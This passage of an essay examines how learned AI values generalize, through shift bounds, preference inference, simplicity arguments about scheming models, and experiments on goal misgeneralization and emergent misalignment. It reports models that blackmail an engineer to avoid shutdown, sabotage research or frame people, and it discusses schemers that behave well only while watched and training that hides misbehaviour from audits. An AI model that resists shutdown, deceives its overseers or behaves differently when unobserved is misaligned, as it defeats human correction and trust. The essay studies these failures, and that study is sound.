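A learner that starts with nine-to-one odds in favor of the proxy still has those odds after a million invoices without forgeries. A universal prior doesn't settle which standard should start with better odds, because that depends on the machine. "There is a signed note" is probably a short description for a system that sees only scanned documents, while "the goods arrived" may be shorter for one connected to the warehouse scales.

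### When the cases in use are different

Suppose now that the suppliers discover that the system pays on any signed note. Forged notes, which never occurred in training, soon accompany 20% of invoices. Learning theorists have bounds for such distribution shifts, and a common one is easy to derive. Let $D$ be the distribution in training, $D'$ the distribution in use, and $H$ the hypothesis class. Then for every $h$ in $H$,

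$$L_{D'}(h) \;\le\; L_D(h) + \Delta + \lambda.$$

Here $\Delta$ measures how different the two distributions look to hypotheses in the class. For each pair of hypotheses in $H$, compare how often they disagree in use with how often they disagree in training, and take the largest difference. The last term is the lowest combined risk that any single hypothesis achieves:

$$\lambda = \min_{g \in H}\,[L_D(g) + L_{D'}(g)].$$

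To see why the bound holds, let $g$ be the hypothesis with that lowest combined risk. In use, $h$ can be wrong only where $g$ is wrong or where the two disagree. They disagree at most $\Delta$ more often in use than in training, and in training they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong. Adding these up gives the bound.

If the class has limited capacity, the company can estimate $\Delta$ by comparing old invoices with new ones, without anyone judging them. Checking $\lambda$ would require correct judgements on the new invoices, and if the company had those, it could measure the system's error rate directly. So it has to assume that some hypothesis in the class does well both in training and in use.

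Even under that assumption, the bound doesn't distinguish the two standards. If the intended standard is right everywhere, $\lambda$ is zero. The standards never disagree in training but disagree about 20% of invoices in use, so $\Delta$ is at least 0.2. Both have zero risk in training, so the bound is the same for both, although one results in every fraudster being paid and the other in none. For large networks, the bound is also usually uninformative. If a network can distinguish new invoices from old ones, for instance by date, the class may contain two hypotheses that agree on every old invoice and disagree on every new one, which makes $\Delta$ equal to 1.

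### Preferences that behaviour can't reveal

Developers might try to avoid the trouble with judges by using inverse reinforcement learning, in which a system infers what people want from what they do. People don't always act in their own interest, so the system has to infer their preferences and their irrationality together. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that even a simplicity preference doesn't separate the two.

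Someone sets an alarm for six every evening, switches it off every morning and sleeps until eight. Most people would say the sleeper wants to get up early but is weak-willed in the morning. A helpful assistant would put the alarm across the room.

Armstrong and Mindermann describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$. The reward function gives a number to each action in each situation, according to how much the person wants it. The planner turns a reward function into behaviour, including all the person's mistakes. The person's actual behaviour is a policy $\pi$, which specifies what they do in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the policy if $p(R) = \pi$. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the system already knows the whole policy, to keep the problem separate from any shortage of data.

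Without further assumptions, every reward function is compatible with every policy, because the planner might ignore the reward function altogether. Researchers usually escape no-free-lunch results of this kind by preferring simple hypotheses. But three very simple pairs also produce exactly the sleeper's behaviour:

- The sleeper wants nothing at all and acts from fixed habit.
- The sleeper wants to set the alarm each evening and switch it off each morning, and always does what they want most at that moment.
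- The sleeper wants to do anything except that, and always does what they want least.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. In the first, the reward function is zero everywhere and the planner $p_\pi$ always outputs $\pi$. In the second, the reward is 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for everything else. The third negates both the planner and the reward function of the second.

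The proof that these pairs are simple has two steps. Anyone who has a compatible pair, including the genuine one, can obtain the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. The policy is therefore at most slightly longer to describe than the pair. And anyone who has the policy can build each degenerate pair with a few extra instructions. For the first pair and any compatible $(p, R)$, with $K$ for Kolmogorov complexity,

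$$K(p_\pi, 0) \;\le\; K(\pi) + c_1 \;\le\; K(p, R) + c_1 + c_2,$$

where $c_1$ and $c_2$ are small constants. So no compatible pair is much simpler than the degenerate ones.

A fourth pair is more worrying because it closely resembles the genuine one. For any planner $p$, let $-p$ be the planner that does with $R$ what $p$ does with $-R$. The two minus signs cancel, so if $(p, R)$ is compatible with the behaviour, $(-p, -R)$ is too, and it takes only a few more bits to describe than $(p, R)$. Under this pair, the sleeper dreads early mornings and sets the alarm in the evening by mistake, so an assistant that accepted it would take the battery out of the alarm.

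### How strong is the theorem?

Like every result about description length, this one depends on the language. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that some language gives the genuine pair a one-symbol name and everything else an enormously long one. Their theorem covers languages they call reasonable, in which operations such as adding a minus sign take few bits. That restriction is fair, but a few bits can change probabilities greatly, since about ten were enough to make "all grue" a thousand times less probable than "all green". The theorem therefore allows a universal prior to favour the genuine pair strongly over its negative, or the reverse, depending on details of the language.

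They also argue that the genuine pair is much more complex than the degenerate ones. If so, a simplicity preference would favor the degenerate pairs in any reasonable language. Their evidence is how detailed human irrationality is. In one experiment, thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers changed how much people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner has to include all of this. But they state the claim only as a conjecture. They couldn't easily prove it, since that would take a formal definition of the genuine pair, which would nearly solve the problem.

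Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't seem to help. The paper sketches a proof that similar results hold when complexity includes running time. Limiting only the reward function's complexity still allows the first degenerate pair, whose reward function is zero, and limiting only the planner's complexity still allows the other two.

To get further, the system needs what Armstrong and Mindermann call normative assumptions, which concern what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake. It can't learn these by observing behaviour. The most common one is that people choose better options more often than worse ones and err at random. This rules out the degenerate pairs that make people consistently choose what they like least, but it is too strong, because an observer who assumed this would conclude that the sleeper prefers to sleep. Armstrong and Mindermann hope that something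 weaker will be enough, such as starting from this assumption and letting the data correct the model of how people plan.

Examining the person's reasoning might also help. In their example, Alice has a strong hand at poker and bets against Bob. She may want his money and have calculated the odds from the cards. Or she may want to flatter him by letting him win, and have judged from his confident manner that he has a better hand. She makes the same bet either way, so an observer would have to follow her reasoning to learn her motive. This would work provided they had correctly identified which part of her brain represents the cards.

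*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a follow-up post by one of the pair, compares the problem to having two theories that make exactly the same predictions. No data will ever change the theories' relative probability, but this doesn't matter in practice because people can use either one. It does matter with preferences, because the two accounts of the sleeper predict the same behaviour but lead an assistant to do opposite things.

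A system that only copies people avoids the theorem because it needs to learn only their policy. But it also copies their mistakes, such as oversleeping. Developers want reward functions when a system should do better than the people it learns from, or act in situations those people have never faced.

Judged examples don't obviously avoid the theorem either. People's judgements are part of their policy, so they reflect both what the judges want and the mistakes they make. Staff who approve an invoice with a forged note may want the company to pay for goods and have failed to check, or they may want it to pay whenever there is a note. Anyone who trains a system on their approvals and hopes it will learn the first goal is relying on a normative assumption about the judges. That assumption is very plausible, but it doesn't come from the data or from a preference for simplicity.

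### Do simple goals favour deception?

Some researchers worry about a kind of proxy that would make an AI system a schemer, meaning that it behaves well in training because it expects this to help it gain power later. Almost any long-term goal could give a system a reason to do this. Carlsmith's *Simplicity arguments for scheming*, part of a longer 2023 report, examines the argument that training will therefore tend to produce schemers. If training favors simple goals, it can lead to the simplest of all the goals that produce scheming. A system that values good behavior for its own sake needs a much more specific goal, such as following instructions honestly, and that goal may be more complex.

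Carlsmith thinks that schemers probably can have simpler goals, but that the difference may be tiny. A schemer still has to understand honesty to fake it. Since both kinds of system contain the concept, a schemer can save only on the parameters needed to specify which concept is its goal. If the network has $2^{50}$ concepts, about a quadrillion, 50 bits are enough to specify any of them. At one parameter per bit, the saving is at most about 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter network.

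Whether this is negligible depends on how training rewards simplicity, which the argument leaves open. If simple goals help only by freeing parameters for other uses, 50 parameters are negligible. But Mingard and colleagues found that in small networks with seven yes-or-no inputs, the probability of a function roughly halved with each additional bit of complexity. If the same held for goals in large networks, a goal 50 bits more complex would be about a quadrillion times less likely. Those small functions are very different from the goals of a large model, so this result is only a reason to be careful with the word "tiny".

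Carlsmith's two further doubts seem stronger. First, a very strong preference for simple goals would lead to strange predictions. If "maximize hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, systems would end up with it even if they were trained to collect gold coins. Second, the usual explanation of why a simplicity preference works doesn't apply to goals. A preference for simple beliefs may succeed because patterns in the world are often simple, but unless there are moral facts to discover, there are no true goals for a simple guess to match.

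Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reject the whole approach. They mainly target a related argument, also discussed by Carlsmith, that training will probably produce a schemer because more goals lead to scheming than don't. They reply that the same reasoning would prove that neural networks always overfit. In one experiment, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples, even though practically all the functions that fit those examples do very badly on the rest of the 100 million possible pairs. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting possibilities provides no evidence about which of them training will find, because training doesn't treat them as equally likely.

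Belrose and Pope pose a dilemma for the simplicity argument. If "simple" means having a short description in a language that gives short names to likely hypotheses, it is only another word for "likely", and intuitions about simplicity don't show which hypotheses are likely. If it refers to the inductive biases of neural networks, people have to study those biases. Belrose and Pope think they count against scheming. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change little, whereas a schemer has to change its behaviour completely when it notices a subtle sign that nobody is watching.

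Carlsmith responded that any direct evidence about these biases deserves its own argument, since it could outweigh the counting argument even for people who found that argument worrying. That seems right, and such evidence is a better basis for the debate.

But both sides have trouble with the choice of language. The simplicity argument works only if "gain power" or "maximize hydrogen" has a shorter name inside the network than "follow the instructions". Carlsmith compares the network's concepts to a numbered database, in which a goal stored at position 15 is quicker to state than one stored at position 125,355. Nobody has a reason to expect the schemers' goals to have the lower numbers. Training full of instructions might well give instructions one of the shortest names, in which case the argument favours the honest system.

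The reply about small changes is open to the same objection, because whether a change is small depends on how the network represents its inputs. Changing one date at the top of a document barely alters the text, but it may greatly alter the activations of a network that has learned to track whether it is being tested.

The evidence that networks generalize also supports less than Belrose and Pope suggest. It comes mostly from test cases that resemble the training cases, and a proxy that agrees with the intended standard on such cases would score equally well. They also cite research in which good performance carried over to test sets that looked fairly different, but the researchers knew the right answers in those tests too. The parallel with overfitting refutes the counting argument as a proof that schemers are likely, but it doesn't show that they are unlikely.

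### Acting without choosing a standard

All these arguments assume that the learner has to end up with one standard. In *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined*, the economist Charles Manski objects to using Occam's razor to pick one theory to act on when several fit the evidence, as scientists often do. He knows of no good reason to think that this leads to good decisions. He recommends keeping every credible theory and choosing an action that does reasonably well whichever of them is true.

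There are several ways to make "reasonably well" precise. The maximin rule picks the action with the best worst outcome. An action's regret under a theory is how much worse it would be than the best action if that theory were true. The minimax-regret rule picks the action whose largest regret across the theories is smallest.

Manski's example is the choice between two medical treatments. Suppose the evidence shows only that treatment A cures between 40% and 60% of patients and treatment B between 30% and 90%. Maximin selects A because its worst-case cure rate is 40%, compared with 30% for B. Minimax regret selects B because its largest possible regret is 30 percentage points, compared with 50 for A, which occurs if A cures 40% and B cures 90%. If the doctors may divide the patients, they minimize the largest regret by giving B to 62.5% of them and A to the rest, which reduces it to about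 19 points.

Manski writes about medicine and climate policy, but the method extends naturally to the invoices. Suppose a £1,000 invoice arrives with a signed note while the warehouse has no record of the goods. The system can't tell from its training which standard the company wants. Say that a wrong refusal costs £200 in goodwill and a question to a member of staff costs £5. These are the regrets:

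| Action | If the company wants to pay for goods | If it wants to pay on notes | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | £1,000 | £0 | £1,000 |
| Refuse | £0 | £200 | £200 |
| Ask | £5 | £5 | £5 |

The system should ask. It decides this without judging which standard is simpler or more probable, and it would make the same decision under any language or prior that kept both standards on the list.

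The approach requires someone to assign numbers to the outcomes, and the person who answers the question must be able to find out whether the goods arrived. The list must also include the intended standard, and Manski notes that decision theory has no way of dealing with possibilities nobody has thought of.

The list also can't contain everything that fits the data. By the counting theorem, for any new invoice, some functions that fit all the training cases output "pay" and others output "don't pay". A system that kept all of them on its list would ask about every invoice, which would make it useless to the company. Manski accepts that people must limit the list to credible theories, and deciding what is credible takes an inductive bias. But this bias can be much weaker than the one needed by a learner that acts on a single hypothesis, because the intended standard only has to be on the list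 and doesn't have to be the simplest one there.

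## How trained values have generalized in experiments

Most AI systems act on whatever training taught them, without listing the credible standards and asking a person when these disagree. If several standards fit the training cases, no theorem determines which one a system will follow elsewhere. Researchers can find out by training a system on cases where two standards agree, then testing it where they differ. They can also check whether a measure of simplicity would have predicted the outcome. Choosing the measure beforehand matters because people can easily call whatever the system learned "simple" once they know the result.

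### The coin at the end of the level

Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, ran the first experiments of this kind on agents trained by reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour so that it earns more reward. In the video game CoinRun, the agent dodges enemies and obstacles and is rewarded for reaching a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still dodged the obstacles but generally ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, because the agent keeps its skills in the new situation but seems to pursue a different goal from the one it was rewarded for.

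An agent that ignores the coin still touches it fairly often, because the coin may lie in its path. *CoinRun* (2023) describes a repeat of the experiment with 100,000 training levels, in which the trained agent got the coin in 59.13% of the levels and a baseline agent in 55.50%. The small difference may only mean that the trained agent was better at avoiding monsters and lava.

Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports another repeat, in which spreading the coins over the last fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere. A similar change worked less well in mazes, where agents had learned to look for a piece of cheese in the upper right corner. The researchers let the cheese appear in a larger and larger region around that corner, but the agents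 kept using the location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large. More varied training helped in both games, but nobody could calculate in advance how much variety an agent would need.

Langosco and colleagues expected agents to learn proxies that were easier than the intended goal, either because the proxies used simpler features or because they gave more frequent feedback. "Move right" sounds simpler than "find the coin", but they didn't measure how hard each goal was to learn on its own. They wrote that moving right "appears to be easier" after they had seen the agent do it. A proper test would have been to train one agent to move right and another to find randomly placed coins, compare how fast they learned, and only then run the main experiment.

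Their other results show how much such a measurement would depend on the learner. The agent had an actor that chose its moves and a critic that estimated how much reward was still to come. The critic's estimates were highest next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not there was a coin. To test whether the actor shared the critic's goal, the researchers made the wall permeable. The agent ran straight through in all 114 cases where it reached the wall, instead of stopping there as the critic's goal would predict. The actor and critic had learned different proxies from the same experience, so "the simplest goal that fits the training levels" doesn't identify one goal even for a single agent.

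In another maze, an agent trained to reach a yellow line had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, and it chose the gem 89% of the time. Someone who knew that small networks learn a digit's colour faster than its shape might have guessed this, but could not have been confident, because those earlier measurements came from a different network and task.

### Bad medical advice and bad behaviour in general

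In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues took language models that had already learned a great deal from text and fine-tuned them, meaning they trained them further, on a smaller set of examples of insecure computer code. The models then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code, for instance by asserting that AI is superior or arguing that women are biologically inferior. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* reports the same effect after training on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or recommendations of extreme sports.

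Examples of bad medical advice fit at least two hypotheses, "give bad advice about medicine and behave normally otherwise" and "give bad advice about everything". The second has no exception, which could make it simpler and explain why models learn it. The same team compared the two hypotheses directly in *Narrow misalignment is hard, emergent misalignment is easy*.

Training a model to give bad advice only on medical questions was difficult at first. After training on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, a model gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones. Mixing in good advice on other subjects didn't separate the two behaviours. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the examples were bad, and diluting the bad advice one to twelve removed nearly all of the bad medical advice as well. Penalizing any change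 in the model's answers on other subjects, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the original model, did separate them. The penalized model gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general test questions.

The team then compared the narrow and broad solutions in three ways. They scaled the learned weights up and down, and found that the broad solution reached a lower loss on the training data and needed a smaller norm to do it. They also disturbed the weights $x$ with noise, replacing them by

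$$x' = \sqrt{1-\varepsilon^2}\,x + \varepsilon y,$$

where $y$ is at right angles to $x$. With $\varepsilon = 0.6$, for example, 80% of the original vector remains. The narrow solution got worse faster at every noise level. Finally, they started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training, and the model became broadly misaligned.

### How far this measures simplicity

A solution's norm is a recognized measure of its simplicity, and gradient descent favours small norms in some linear models. These comparisons are therefore much better evidence of a simplicity preference than the remark that being evil is a simple idea. They still don't isolate that preference, because the broad solution also fitted the training data better than the other one.

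One of the researchers suggested a reason in the discussion below the post. To stay narrow, a model has to recognize each medical question before it gives bad advice. Suppose it misses one in twenty. It gives the training answer a probability of 0.9 when it recognizes the question and 0.01 when it doesn't. A broadly misaligned model always gives that answer a probability of 0.8. The narrow model does better on 95% of the questions, but its average log loss is 0.33, compared with 0.22 for the broad one, because its loss on the few misses is so large. A reader objected that language models are very good at telling when a question is medical. The team had not yet tested the explanation, but if it is right, models become broadly misaligned partly because that reduces their training error.

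The norm also covers only the weights added in fine-tuning, so it measures how far the model has moved from where it started. With different earlier training, the narrow solution could be the smaller change. The broad solution was the larger change when measured by outputs instead of weights. Even on medical questions, its answers differed from the original model's about twice as much as the narrow solution's did.

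The researchers chose these measures to explain a result they already knew. Only the return to broad misalignment comes close to a prediction, since a solution that training prefers should reappear once the penalty is gone. A stricter test would use the method of Marty and colleagues, who estimated the description length of a rule from how slowly a network learns it:

$$L(p) \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big[\log p_N(y_i \mid x_i) - \log p_i(y_i \mid x_i)\big].$$

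Here $p_i$ is the network after training on the first $i-1$ cases and $p_N$ is the final network, so the sum is the network's extra loss while it is still learning. Researchers could forecast the result of the usual experiment by calculating this sum for a model that learns to give bad advice on all subjects, and for a copy that learns to give bad advice on medicine and good advice elsewhere. Such forecasts worked well for digits and colours, but that task had two clearly separate features.

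### Distance as a forecast

Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, made forecasts from the model before its harmful training, using distance rather than simplicity. They collected 822 prompts from real chatbot conversations, keeping only those that a model could plausibly answer in an evil way. They ran the original model on these prompts and on the training prompts, and recorded the activations in its middle layers. A prompt's distance was one minus the cosine similarity between its activations and the average for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, another model scored the fine-tuned model's answers for evilness from 0 to 100.

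The trained models gave more evil answers to prompts closer to their training data. Across 12 combinations of model and training set, the rank correlation between a prompt's distance from the training data and the evilness of the answers averaged −0.73. For the original models it was only −0.07, so the closer prompts weren't simply more provocative to begin with.

The figure of −0.73 somewhat overstates how well distance predicts where bad behaviour will spread. It is based on averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, which smooths out much of the noise, and it comes from each model's best-performing layer, although many other layers showed the same pattern. Distance also doesn't predict whether the training will cause much bad behaviour. It failed as a predictor when the researchers paraphrased the prompts or added random words. A more complex measure worked better in those cases, but they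 had fitted it to the evilness scores of models that were already misaligned.

Another of their experiments is harder to reconcile with the idea that models simply prefer the broad rule. They rewrote the same bad medical advice as computer code, and the insecure code as advice. The versions in code format caused far less misalignment, with an average drop of 52.5%. "Behave badly everywhere" is an equally simple rule in both cases, so its simplicity can't explain the difference. "Only in code" may well be an easier exception to learn than "only in medicine", because code looks so unlike conversation. But without a measurement of how hard each exception is to learn, the appeal to simplicity would have fitted the opposite results just as well.

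Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, varied the learning-rate schedule while training a model on risky financial advice, to see whether any run would avoid the broad solution. No run combined clearly better general behaviour with an equally low training loss, and in most of their experiments a lower loss went with more misalignment. This agrees with the finding that the broad solution fits better, although they varied the schedule for only one model and one training set. They also fine-tuned models on human-written chemistry answers from a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused more misalignment, but even the most upvoted caused some. Good answers give a model no reason to infer that it should be harmful, so part of the effect may be that new training overwrites earlier safety training.

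How a model generalizes sometimes depends on a feature of the training data that nobody had considered. The experiments in *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) at first seemed to show that a few good examples could almost immediately undo emergent misalignment. Much of this effect depended on the length of the responses in the training data. When the researchers evened out the lengths while preserving the content, they could repeatedly switch the models between good and bad behaviour.

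### Teaching Claude why

All these experiments made well-behaved models worse. Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models, has reported what happened when it tried to do the reverse. Earlier tests had put models in fictional dilemmas where they could reach a goal by unethical means, and some models blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, trained copies of Claude Sonnet 4 on different sets of examples and measured how often they blackmailed someone, sabotaged research or framed someone for a crime. These are the approximate averages over the three tests:

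| Training examples | Size in tokens | Misaligned actions |
|---|---|---|
| None added | – | 22% |
| The AI behaves well in dilemmas like those in the tests | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, and the AI explains its values | 30 million | 3% |
| A larger set with such explanations | 85 million | 1% |
| A user faces a dilemma, and the AI gives advice | 3 million | 1% |

The dilemmas in the second row closely resembled the tests, and the AI behaved well in all of them, but training on them helped surprisingly little. The advice in the last row resembled the tests much less, because the AI only talked to a user and took no action itself, but it worked as well as a set 28 times its size. The quality of the answers mattered most. Claude had revised each answer to agree with its constitution, a document that sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave and why. Without that revision,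 the rate was 19%.

Kutasov and colleagues also ran broader automated audits on situations they had kept out of training. The model trained on advice had the best overall score. Training on dilemmas like those in the tests improved the test scores but did not reduce misbehaviour in the audits. Anthropic had seen the same problem in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on the artificial dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5.

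Examples of bad medical advice made models behave badly in general, a result known as emergent misalignment, while examples of good behaviour in dilemmas seem to have taught mainly good behaviour in similar dilemmas. This contrast is a problem for anyone who expects models to learn the broader rule because it is simpler, since "behave well" has no more exceptions than "behave badly". The experiments also differed in other ways, including the models and the amount of data, and a model that already behaves well in most situations has less room to improve. But a useful simplicity measure would have to predict both results, and neither team had one that did.

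Kutasov and colleagues made a different kind of prediction, based on a hypothesis about where a model's bad behaviour came from. They suspected that safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of ordinary chat, didn't cover cases where the model acts on its own, so the model fell back on what it had learned from earlier text, including science fiction about dangerous AI. In one test, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If this explanation was right, changing the earlier text should help. They therefore trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories about admirable AIs, few or none of which involved blackmail. With a large, well-constructed set, the rate of blackmail fell from 65% to 19%, and in experiments with a smaller model the benefits lasted through later reinforcement learning. The prediction succeeded, but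 it didn't involve comparing how simple the alternatives were. The researchers also say they don't fully understand why documents work better than chats.

### The same training with different results

Earlier training can determine which values a model learns from a given set of examples. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models first on documents discussing a model specification, which describes how a model should behave, and then on examples of good conduct. Two models trained on the same examples, but on documents about different specifications, could end up with different values. A Bayesian would expect this, since examples that fit both sets of values leave the prior odds unchanged. Marty and colleagues suggest a similar effect in terms of description length, where a model that has already learned a lot of structure needs fewer additional bits to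 learn a complex rule. On that view, the documents would reduce the number of bits needed to learn some values, and a simplicity measure could predict which values a model learns only if it were taken after the model had been trained on the documents.

Results also vary between models. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, tried to reproduce a finding by OpenAI that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improves behaviour much more widely. They succeeded with one open model, including on subjects excluded from training, but got much weaker results with others. They suspect that their data weren't good enough for the newer models, or that those models had less room for improvement. These explanations are plausible, but they proposed them after seeing the results.

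Training against a test sometimes produces improvements that carry over beyond it. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents look for training methods to reduce ten kinds of failure, including deception. For each kind, the agents tried to improve scores on several safety benchmarks at once without much loss of general ability. The best methods also worked on a benchmark the agents hadn't used, in audits with longer conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Using several benchmarks may have made it harder to improve the scores by a narrow trick, though this is a guess.

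So the record is mixed, and people who work on these systems don't assume that good behaviour will carry over to new contexts. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, written for the Anthropic team that studies the internal workings of models, Lindsey (2026) reports that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Better forecasts would require measuring the training process. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a framework for quantifying which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. The framework doesn't assume that the favoured traits are simple, which seems sensible given how little simplicity has helped with prediction so far.

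### What a good audit result establishes

Suppose auditors draw 1,000 scenarios at random from a large collection and the system behaves well in all of them. They can then be 95% confident that its rate of misbehaviour on that collection is below 0.3%, without knowing why it behaves well or whether its values are simple. But that still allows up to 3,000 failures in a million cases, and the figure applies only to cases drawn the same way.

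Developers also use audits to choose between training methods. As with the mangoes set aside for a final choice, if the audit is large enough, the system with the best score is very likely close to the best of those tested, on the kind of scenario the developers chose. But this guarantee is model-relative, and all the systems might share a flaw that none of the scenarios reveals. For example, if a company's invoice audits contain no forged notes, the system that pays on any signed note would get full marks.

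Even this limited guarantee requires that the scenarios stay out of training. If developers train on them, or keep adjusting their methods until the scores improve, a good score may mean only that the system has learned to handle those scenarios. Kutasov and colleagues call training on cases like the test risky because it can make misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much rarer. They chose models that had finished pretraining before Anthropic published the blackmail scenario, so their pretraining data couldn't have included it. They also say that the later Claude Opus 4.5's 0% rate of misbehaviour on these tests doesn't guarantee safety in all situations.

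Auditors could learn more if they knew why a system had behaved well, since good reasons might carry over to untested situations. Systems often write out their reasoning, but Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the steps. Auditors who rely on what such a system writes may therefore see that it acted correctly without learning which standard it applied.
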